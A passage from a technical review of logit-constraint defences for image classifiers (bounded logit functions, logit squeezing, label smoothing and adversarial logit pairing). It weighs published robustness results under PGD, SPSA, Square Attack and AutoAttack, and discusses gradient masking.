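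The sine repeats every 2π, however, so a pre-logit of 7.85 gives the same logit as one of 1.57. Some optimal pre-logits are small but others are arbitrarily large, so a sine limits the logits without strictly limiting the pre-logits. A change of π in a pre-logit can also move the logit from its highest value to its lowest. A function with a single crest and a single trough avoids the repetition and is more like BLF. All three functions are flat at the optimum, so weak gradients are a concern for all of them.

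### How Kanai and colleagues tested it

The main experiments used two networks for each dataset. For MNIST, the smaller network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the larger had four convolutional and three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, the networks were a ResNet-18 and a much wider network, WideResNet-34-10. The experiments compared BLF with squeezing, smoothing and an unregularised baseline, first with standard training and then with adversarial training.

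The networks faced several attacks:

- PGD started from a random point. On MNIST it took 40 steps of 0.01, with budgets up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it took 100 steps of 2/255, with budgets up to 20/255.
- SPSA had a budget of 0.15 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with at most 40 and 10 iterations. Kanai and colleagues could not afford the original, more demanding settings.
- Square Attack had the same budgets as SPSA and 5,000 queries per image.
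- Auto-PGD, in an appendix, attacked the cross-entropy loss and also aimed at particular wrong classes.

For each regularisation method they tried five strengths and reported the best. For the gradient-free attacks they chose the best strength separately for each attack, and they trained only one network per strength. They had no validation split, so they chose the strength using the same images on which they computed the reported score.

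This procedure inflates the score of every method that has a strength to tune, because that score is the best of five while the baseline has a single attempt. A method's scores under two attacks may also come from different networks, so no single network may have achieved both. Picking the best of five can easily explain a difference of one or two points, but not a rise from 0.3% to 30%.

### Standard training under PGD, SPSA and Square Attack

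Under PGD, the best method depended on the network and the attack budget. BLF was best on both MNIST networks at budgets of 0.2 and above. Below 0.2, smoothing was best on the smaller MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, smoothing was best with the ResNet-18 and BLF with the wider network.

The gradient-free attacks gave an equally mixed ranking. All figures are accuracies in per cent after standard training.

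| Network | Attack | Baseline | Squeezing | Smoothing | BLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller | SPSA | 53.5 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| MNIST, smaller | Square | 51.5 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 59.4 |
| MNIST, larger | SPSA | 51.3 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 82.4 |
| MNIST, larger | Square | 35.6 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SPSA | 0.3 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Square | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
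| CIFAR-10, wide | SPSA | 0.1 | 42.1 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Square | 0.2 | 30.2 | 38.4 | 30.8 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods seem to help an otherwise defenceless network withstand a fair share of attacks, without training on adversarial examples. But their ranking depends on the attack. On the wide network, squeezing was far ahead under SPSA but last under Square Attack. If the figures measured true robustness, the ranking should vary less between attacks, even allowing for the single training runs.

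### What Auto-PGD left

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the BLF ResNet-18 to 3.8% when it attacked the cross-entropy loss, and to 0.0% when it targeted particular wrong classes. Accuracy with squeezing and smoothing also fell to 0.0%. Almost every image on which SPSA and Square Attack had failed therefore had an adversarial example within the same budget.

A low confidence cap may help explain why targeting caused the last few points of the fall in accuracy. With γ = 1, a BLF network at its optimum gives each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 5%, so the cross-entropy gradient averages over all nine. A targeted attack avoids this averaging. But most of the fall came before targeting, which suggests that Auto-PGD's step-size rule mattered more.

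Attacks on cross-entropy can fail in the same way even when a network has no deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marked ballots, reports that PGD, Auto-PGD and MIM, a related momentum-based attack, all failed to reduce a ResNet-20's accuracy to 0%, even when they could change every pixel completely. MIM still left 16% accuracy on one version of the data. No network can be robust to changes that large, so the attacks must have been at fault.

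On MNIST, the smaller BLF network still classified 57.0% of the images correctly under Auto-PGD at a budget of 0.15. That is half the usual MNIST budget, and even the undefended baseline classified 51.5% correctly under Square Attack at this level. BLF may have contributed to the 57.0%, but the small budget probably explains part of it.

The larger MNIST network shows a clear sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 75.8% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but only 56.1% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) lists the usual checks for masking, one of which is that white-box attacks should beat black-box ones because they have more information. The MNIST network failed this check by almost 20 points. The ResNet-18 passed it, with 3.8% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 31.7% under Square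 Attack, but was still not robust. Passing the check shows only that the gradients give the attacker some useful information.

### The replies to the charge of masking

Kanai and colleagues knew that Mosbach and colleagues had attributed the gains from squeezing to masked gradients. They offered several pieces of evidence that masking was not the only cause.

**Swapping BLF for tanh.** The first test concerned BLF's misleading gradients beyond its turning points. Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with BLF, replaced BLF with tanh, and ran PGD on the altered network. They then restored BLF and tested the network on the resulting images. Because tanh always rises, its gradient pushes the pre-logits in the right direction even when they are larger than 2.40. The swap barely affected the network, whose clean accuracy was 94.58% with either function.

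With standard training, the swapped attack was stronger than ordinary PGD only at budgets above 10/255. Kanai and colleagues concluded that BLF does not rely only on misleading gradients beyond its turning points.

The reversal was evidently not what stopped PGD at 8/255, but the swap fixes only that defect. The altered attack still followed the cross-entropy loss with a fixed step size, so it could still average over the wrong classes or get stuck on a local peak. Its gradients were also still weakened by tanh, whose slope at 2.4 is only 0.03. The 0.0% shows that both versions of PGD missed adversarial examples that existed, so some such obstacle was at work.

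The equal clean accuracies also suggest, though Kanai and colleagues don't stress this, that BLF and tanh nearly always pick the same class on ordinary images. The trained network could therefore use the class with the highest pre-logit as its prediction. An attacker can then target the gap between two pre-logits and ignore BLF.

Kanai and colleagues argued that masked gradients can't account for the rise from 0.3% to 31.7%, because Square Attack uses random search. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it is guided by the class scores, and a function that is flat near its peak makes improvements in those scores small and irregular. The search can therefore run out of queries before it finds an adversarial example. The 0.0% result directly contradicts the conclusion that the model is robust.

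**Smaller operator norms.** The third reply doesn't depend on an attack. Kanai and colleagues measured the L-infinity operator norm of each convolutional layer in the ResNet-18 and averaged over the layers. A layer's operator norm is the most it can stretch its input, as measured in the L-infinity norm.

| Standard training | Average operator norm |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.6 |
| Squeezing | 17.1 |
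| Smoothing | 10.1 |
| BLF | 11.2 |
| BLF with learnable γ | 20.1 |

The product of the layers' norms bounds the Lipschitz constant, so lower values are desirable. Interestingly, constraining the logits changes weights deep inside the network. This measurement is valid regardless of the Auto-PGD results, but it isn't evidence of robustness on the scale that matters.

The bound is far too loose. A ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions on its main path, and 11.2¹⁷ is about 7 × 10¹⁷. Even ignoring the other layers, a logit gap of 2.4 would guarantee a distance of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the 0–1 pixel scale. A standard ResNet-18 also normalises the output of each convolution, which cancels any uniform change in the size of its weights, so a smaller norm may not make the network less sensitive to changes in its input. Smoothing had a lower norm than BLF yet also ended at 0.0%.

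Kanai and colleagues' 2022 paper tests robustness by comparing the logit gap with the slope. The bounded logit function (BLF) also shrinks the gap, so a lower operator norm alone doesn't show whether BLF improves robustness by this test.

Finally, Kanai and colleagues showed that random noise changed the loss of the regularised networks less. This is the weakest of the four replies. BLF is flat around its optimum by construction, so a small change in the pre-logits hardly affects the loss. Random noise is also a far weaker test than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

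A flat loss surface can be a symptom of gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) finds that label smoothing produces smooth loss surfaces close to the training data, which suppress the gradients that attacks need. Kanai and colleagues observed the same flatness but interpreted it in the opposite way, and the 0.0% result favours the masking interpretation.

BLF could still have some benefit despite the 0.0% result, which applies to one network at one budget. The typical distance to an error could have grown from, say, 1/255 to 3/255 without changing the result at 8/255. Showing such a gain would require strong attacks at small budgets, or an attack that searches for the smallest successful change.

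### Is it useful against weaker attackers?

Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails against strong attacks but maintain that it can still help under weaker threat models. There is some support for this claim. An attacker who sees only the class scores and is limited to 5,000 queries per image would fool the baseline ResNet-18 on nearly every image, but would fail on almost a third with BLF. The defence adds one function before softmax and leaves clean accuracy at about 94.6%.

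However, the benefit depends on the attacker staying weak. Square Attack already succeeded on roughly two thirds of the images the network would otherwise have classified correctly, and an attacker could give it more queries. SPSA did better still, lowering accuracy to 23.4%, even though Kanai and colleagues had reduced its settings to save computation. An attacker with the weights can succeed on essentially every image. BLF could reasonably serve as an easily added obstacle where queries are expensive and the model is secret, but it gives no worst-case guarantee.

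### Later discussion of BLF

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the BLF results, and later work has paid the function little attention.

The later designs most similar to BLF, such as the tanh networks of Tuna and colleagues, use increasing functions and openly rely on vanishing gradients. All five researchers behind BLF later co-wrote the 2022 paper, which aims for wider logit gaps instead of smaller logits. In it, they warn that PGD often misses adversarial examples, and they judge every method by its accuracy under AutoAttack.

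## Logit constraints combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training already makes a network's logits smaller, so a further constraint may add little. It could even do harm, because training depends on PGD to find adversarial examples, and a constraint that hinders PGD would leave the network learning from weaker ones. But most logit constraints require almost no extra computation, so even a gain of one or two points would be worthwhile if it held up under strong attacks.

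### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing in the same paper as logit squeezing. It adds a penalty on the difference between the logits z(x) of a clean image and the logits z(x′) of its attacked version:

J + λ · (average over the batch of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂²)

J is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the cat example, the clean logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the attacked logits are 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62.

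Kannan and colleagues computed J on batches with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Adversarial training gives the network a label for each image, but no information that an attacked image is closer to its own clean version than to other images of the same class. Kannan and colleagues intended pairing to supply that information.

On small datasets the gains were modest. Under PGD, pairing raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The gain on ImageNet was much larger. Under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 1.5% for the best earlier defence, 3.9% for adversarial training and 27.9% with pairing. None of these attacks used more than ten steps.

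### Longer attacks on paired networks

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) refuted the ImageNet claim within a few months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they attacked a logit-pairing network released by Kannan and colleagues. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

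Engstrom and colleagues also found that the paired network's loss surface was bumpier around some images than a standard network's. PGD needed more steps to succeed on the paired network but still succeeded at nearly the same rate.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result but replied that their 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the released network learned to classify from clean images only, so attacked images influenced its training only through the pairing penalty. Engstrom and colleagues criticise this design because it departs from the min-max problem behind adversarial training. The training attacks also aimed at a particular wrong class instead of seeking the highest loss. The 0.6% is therefore strong evidence against pairing as a replacement for adversarial training on ImageNet, but it does not show whether pairing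 helps when a network also learns to classify attacked images.

Mosbach and colleagues tested logit constraints combined with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent under their strongest PGD attack, which used large steps and many restarts. The first column shows which images the classification loss used.

| Images in the classification loss | Pairing | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 16/255 |
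|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Yes | 88.9 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Half clean, half attacked | No | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Half clean, half attacked | Yes | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Attacked only | No | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Attacked only | Yes | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

Pairing raised accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, when half of each batch was attacked. When the whole batch was attacked, pairing made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so its sampling error is roughly one point. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 7.3% to 10.5%, but it could easily explain the fall from 6.7% to 6.4%.

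The difference may arise because pairing gives attacked images more influence on the weights, which matters less when every image in the batch is already attacked. This explanation fits the results on Tiny ImageNet, where removing the clean images helped more than pairing did, but not those on CIFAR-10, where removing them slightly lowered robust accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from a distorted loss surface that still hides some adversarial examples.

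Logit pairing without any classification loss on attacked images had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 but failed almost completely on Tiny ImageNet. A network that Kannan and colleagues fine-tuned this way for Tiny ImageNet had 31.8% accuracy under the default attack and 3.6% under the strongest one.

### How pairing shrinks the logits

Summers and Dinneen argue that pairing works largely by making logits smaller. For a class c with logit z on the clean image and z′ on the attacked one, they write the penalty as ½(z − z′)² and follow its effect on training:

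1. The slope of the penalty is z − z′ with respect to the clean logit and z′ − z with respect to the attacked logit. Training moves each logit against its slope, so the two logits approach each other.
2. An attack normally lowers the true class's logit and raises the wrong ones. Pairing therefore lowers the true logit of the clean image and raises its wrong logits. On the attacked image it does the reverse.
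3. The cross-entropy loss on the attacked image already pushes the attacked logits in that direction, and it is typically about ten times as large as the pairing penalty.
4. The main new effect is therefore on the clean image, where pairing narrows the gap between the true logit and the others. Label smoothing and logit squeezing do the same.

In the cat example, the slopes for the clean logits are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. A training step lowers the "cat" logit and raises the other two.

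They also consider the overall scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by γ multiplies the penalty by γ², so the penalty always falls as γ approaches zero. Only the cross-entropy loss prevents the logits from collapsing, because reducing it requires some difference between the classes' logits.

To test this, Summers and Dinneen trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Pairing reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02, a fall of about 30% in standard deviation. They then added logit squeezing to adversarial training without pairing. At the best strength, squeezing improved accuracy under ten-step PGD by slightly more than half as much as pairing had. Adding squeezing to a network already trained with pairing lowered its accuracy at every strength they tried, which suggests that the two penalties have overlapping effects.

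The rest of the gain may come from pairing directly penalising the network's slopes, which squeezing does not do. Pairing has this effect because the distance between clean and attacked logits depends on those slopes. A network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to the pixels, which makes it more robust, but it can also shrink all its logits without becoming more robust.

### Separating the two effects

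Expanding the squared distance shows both parts of the penalty:

‖z − z′‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2 z·z′

The first two terms are squeezing penalties on the clean and attacked logits, and the last term rewards agreement between them. In the cat example, the terms give 5 + 4.22 − 8.6 = 0.62. Their effects are not fully separate, because the three terms partly cancel. For example, adding 5 to every logit of both images makes the norms much larger but leaves the distance at 0.62.

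Summers and Dinneen replaced the agreement term with the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities and weighted the norms separately. These changes improved on ordinary pairing by 1.9 points under ten-step PGD. Their final method, LRM (logit regularisation methods), also includes label smoothing and a form of mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with labels blended to match.

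| CIFAR-10 training, ε = 0.03 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| With pairing | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Taking 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20 hardly changed any of these figures, so the gains do not depend on the attack being short. Under SPSA, however, pairing's lead over plain adversarial training fell from about three points to 0.7, and LRM's lead fell from almost six points to 2.5. Summers and Dinneen conclude that both methods probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 PGD steps cannot detect, but that a real gain remains. The evidence for the remaining gain is thin, because they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images and each figure therefore has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

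This also weakens the result that squeezing recovers half of pairing's benefit. Summers and Dinneen measured that benefit with ten-step PGD, and most of it disappeared under SPSA. Squeezing may have reproduced mainly the part of the benefit that came from masking.

LRM's advantage was also smaller on other datasets. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was 3.0 points higher than that of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points higher on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, LRM lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points.

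### Bounded logits and the choice of attack

Kanai and colleagues added logit squeezing, label smoothing and BLF to adversarial training and compared the results with TRADES. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both versions of Auto-PGD used five restarts.

| Network | Method | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | SPSA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
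| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 48.6 | 46.1 | 56.6 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-18 | With squeezing | 50.8 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-18 | With smoothing | 50.5 | 47.6 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-18 | With BLF | 51.5 | 46.2 | 58.7 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 52.6 | 49.9 | 57.4 | 55.3 |
| WideResNet | Adversarial training | 53.1 | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| WideResNet | With squeezing | 53.0 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
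| WideResNet | With smoothing | 54.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| WideResNet | With BLF | 55.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| WideResNet | TRADES | 55.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 59.4 |

Against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, BLF was almost three points more accurate than plain adversarial training on both networks. When Auto-PGD used the DLR loss and targeted specific wrong classes, BLF was 0.1 points more accurate on the ResNet-18 and 0.6 points less accurate on the WideResNet. TRADES was the most accurate method under the targeted attack on both networks.

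Switching to the targeted attack lowered the BLF networks' accuracy by about five points, compared with 1.5 to 3.4 points for the other methods. This suggests that BLF makes the cross-entropy loss harder to attack without moving the boundaries between classes much further from the images.

A test with random noise supports this explanation. Kanai and colleagues moved eight training images by up to 16/255 along each of two random directions and measured how much the cross-entropy loss varied. The average range was 0.269 for plain adversarial training, about 0.16 with squeezing or smoothing, and only 0.0068 with BLF. TRADES had almost the same range as plain adversarial training, 0.263, but was clearly more robust under the targeted attack, so a flat loss is a poor indicator of robustness.

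BLF's limit on the logits could by itself produce much of this flatness. With γ = 0.1 and ten classes, the loss stays between about 2.09 and 2.52, however wrong the prediction is. The narrow range alone does not stop PGD, but logits this similar also produce the averaged gradient that a targeted attack avoids. Training could have the same problem, because Kanai and colleagues generated their training examples with seven steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

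They had attributed BLF's success to smaller operator norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. After adversarial training, the average norm in the ResNet-18 was 17.1 without a constraint, 13.3 with TRADES and 4.4 with BLF. BLF was still 3.7 points behind TRADES under the targeted attack, which suggests that these norms are not a good measure of robustness.

Kanai and colleagues also suggested that squeezing and smoothing were less effective than BLF because they add terms that complicate the min-max problem, whereas BLF leaves the training objective unchanged. The targeted results do not support this, since squeezing and smoothing did slightly better than BLF on both networks.

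Squeezing and smoothing gained 1.3 and 1.5 points over plain adversarial training on the ResNet-18 under the targeted attack. On the WideResNet, squeezing lost 0.2 points and smoothing gained 0.4. These differences are too small to establish a benefit, because each method's figure is again the best of five attempts and plain adversarial training had only one. TRADES also had five attempts, but its leads of 3.8 and 2.2 points are harder to explain by the choice of the best attempt.

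The MNIST results add little, because a constraint had almost no room to improve accuracy. At a budget of 0.15, every version of the larger network was between 98.1% and 98.3% accurate under the targeted attack.

### Penalties that do not favour small logits

If pairing helps because it shrinks the logits, removing that effect should remove the benefit. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, tested a version of pairing that ignores the overall size of the logits. They divide each logit vector by its L2 norm before comparing the two:

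(1 − p) · ‖ z(x)/‖z(x)‖₂ − z(x′)/‖z(x′)‖₂ ‖₂²

The weight 1 − p, where p is the network's confidence on the clean image, makes the penalty stronger for images the network is unsure about. Without this weight, the penalty for the cat example is about 0.13. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would leave it at 0.13 but raise the ordinary pairing penalty from 0.62 to 62. Training therefore cannot reduce the new penalty just by shrinking the logits.

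Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, go further and reward wide gaps. Their measure resembles a standard deviation, except that it compares each class's probability with that of the true class y instead of with the average:

M = √[ Σ (p_k − p_y)² / (K − 1) ], summed over all K classes

In the cat example, M is about 0.50, and dividing the logits by 10 would reduce it to 0.05. Training subtracts a multiple of M from the loss only for attacked images that the network classifies correctly, so larger gaps on these images lower the loss. Misclassified images are excluded because the network could increase M on them by making the true class even less probable.

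The next table compares the two methods and ordinary pairing on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Before" is the result for adversarial training alone, from the same paper. Accuracies are in per cent, and the PGD attack took 20 steps.

| Added penalty | Network | PGD, before | PGD, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairing | ResNet-18 | 50.29 | 52.37 | 46.33 | 46.13 |
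| Normalised pairing | ResNet-18 | 50.29 | 51.56 | 46.33 | 46.60 |
| Ordinary pairing | WideResNet-32-10 | 48.77 | 53.55 | 47.78 | 49.68 |
| Standard-deviation term | ResNet-18 | 52.78 | 53.43 | 47.95 | 49.56 |
| Standard-deviation term | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.32 | 56.78 | 51.92 | 53.57 |

Ordinary pairing looked much better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, it gained two points under PGD but lost slightly under AutoAttack. On the wider network, it gained almost five points under PGD and two under AutoAttack. The standard-deviation term gained more under AutoAttack (1.6 points) than under PGD (about half a point). Masking usually produces larger gains under the weaker attack, PGD, so this is some evidence that the term's gains don't come from masking.

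Normalised pairing gained only 0.3 points under AutoAttack, but it did not lower clean accuracy as ordinary pairing did. On the ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 84.28% with adversarial training alone, 79.74% with ordinary pairing and 84.77% with normalised pairing. On CIFAR-100, normalised pairing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.85% to 24.82%, while ordinary pairing lowered it slightly. Shrinking the logits was therefore unnecessary for these gains, and it may explain the lower clean accuracy with ordinary pairing. But the normalised version also weights images differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of logit size.

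The results of Fakorede and colleagues are more reliable than most in this area because they trained each network three times, with standard deviations of around 0.1 points. The term also raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, 1.2 on SVHN and 2.1 on Tiny ImageNet, and added 1.1 to 2.6 points to TRADES on CIFAR-10, depending on the network. These gains are similar to those of the one-vs-the-rest loss, which also widens the gaps. Both results are evidence against the idea that adversarially trained networks need even smaller logits.

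Liu and colleagues' main proposal is to replace the network's weights after each epoch with a mixture of the current weights and the previous epoch's mixture. The previous mixture's share is (n + 1)/(n + 10) after n epochs, so it grows from 18% after the first epoch to 93% after 120. This makes the boundaries between classes move more smoothly and reduces overfitting late in training.

On the WideResNet-32-10, mixing the weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.78% to 48.35%. Adding a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs raised it further, to 52.35% with ordinary pairing, 53.73% with TRADES and 53.83% with normalised pairing. TRADES compares probabilities and normalised pairing compares the relative sizes of logits, yet their results are almost identical. Making the outputs for clean and attacked images agree seems to matter much more here than the size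 of the logits.

### Logit distances under unfamiliar attacks

Penalising changes in the logits may also help against types of attack that a network has not met in training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a penalty similar to pairing:

λ · (average over the images of max ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂)

The maximum is over all permitted changes to the image. Ordinary pairing reuses the image that PGD found by raising the classification loss, whereas this penalty requires a separate search for the change that moves the logits furthest. Dai and colleagues approximate this search with a single step to save time.

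They support the penalty with a theorem about two attacks. Let D₁ and D₂ be the greatest distances that the attacks can move an image's logits. Apart from a term for sampling error, the difference between the network's average losses under the two attacks is at most

M₁ · (average of D₁ + D₂)

where M₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the logits. If neither attack can move the logits far, robustness to one should carry over to the other.

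A tighter bound in the theorem does not necessarily mean fewer classification errors. Halving all the logits halves D₁ and D₂ and tightens the bound, but every adversarial example still causes a misclassification. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, as Dai and colleagues note, and the error rate is bounded but not Lipschitz, because it jumps whenever the predicted class changes.

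The benefit against the attack used in training was small. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 50.98% to 51.47% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.53% to 83.18%. The robust accuracies come from only two parts of AutoAttack, targeted Auto-PGD and FAB, so the full attack could give lower figures.

The gains against other attacks were much larger. Accuracy rose from 6.34% to 19.50% under StAdv, which slightly bends the image by shifting pixels, and from 56.27% to 61.02% under ReColor, which changes its colours. For a network trained on attacks in the L2 norm, a stronger penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%. When Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned it on StAdv alone, its accuracy under L2 attacks fell by 7.6 points, compared with 24.3 points for a network trained without the penalty.

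These results may be too optimistic, because the StAdv and ReColor attacks ran for only 20 steps each, and longer attacks have often reversed the gains from logit penalties. Still, Dai and colleagues saw improvements for many combinations of attacks, so this use of logit distances deserves stronger tests.

They also tried a penalty that takes less compute, which measures how far random noise moves the logits. With uniform noise, accuracy under StAdv rose to 42.25%, but accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell by more than ten percentage points to 40.59%. Training on attacked images did not make up for random noise being a weak substitute for an attack.

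### Where CIFAR-10 robustness stands

The highest AutoAttack accuracy for any of these logit methods is 56.82% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Fakorede and colleagues reached it by combining the standard-deviation term with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's collection reached 75.28%, more than 18 points higher.

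The strongest models on RobustBench lead in large part because they use very large networks and many synthetic training images. Even at a moderate scale, more data can matter more than the choice of penalty. In the 2022 paper that introduced the one-vs-the-rest method SOVR, plain adversarial training with a million synthetic images reached 59.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any of the logit methods above.

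The training recipes behind the leading models usually build on TRADES, which sets no target for the size of the logits. Some of these recipes include mild label smoothing as a minor addition to adversarial training, but logit squeezing and bounded functions before softmax are not standard.
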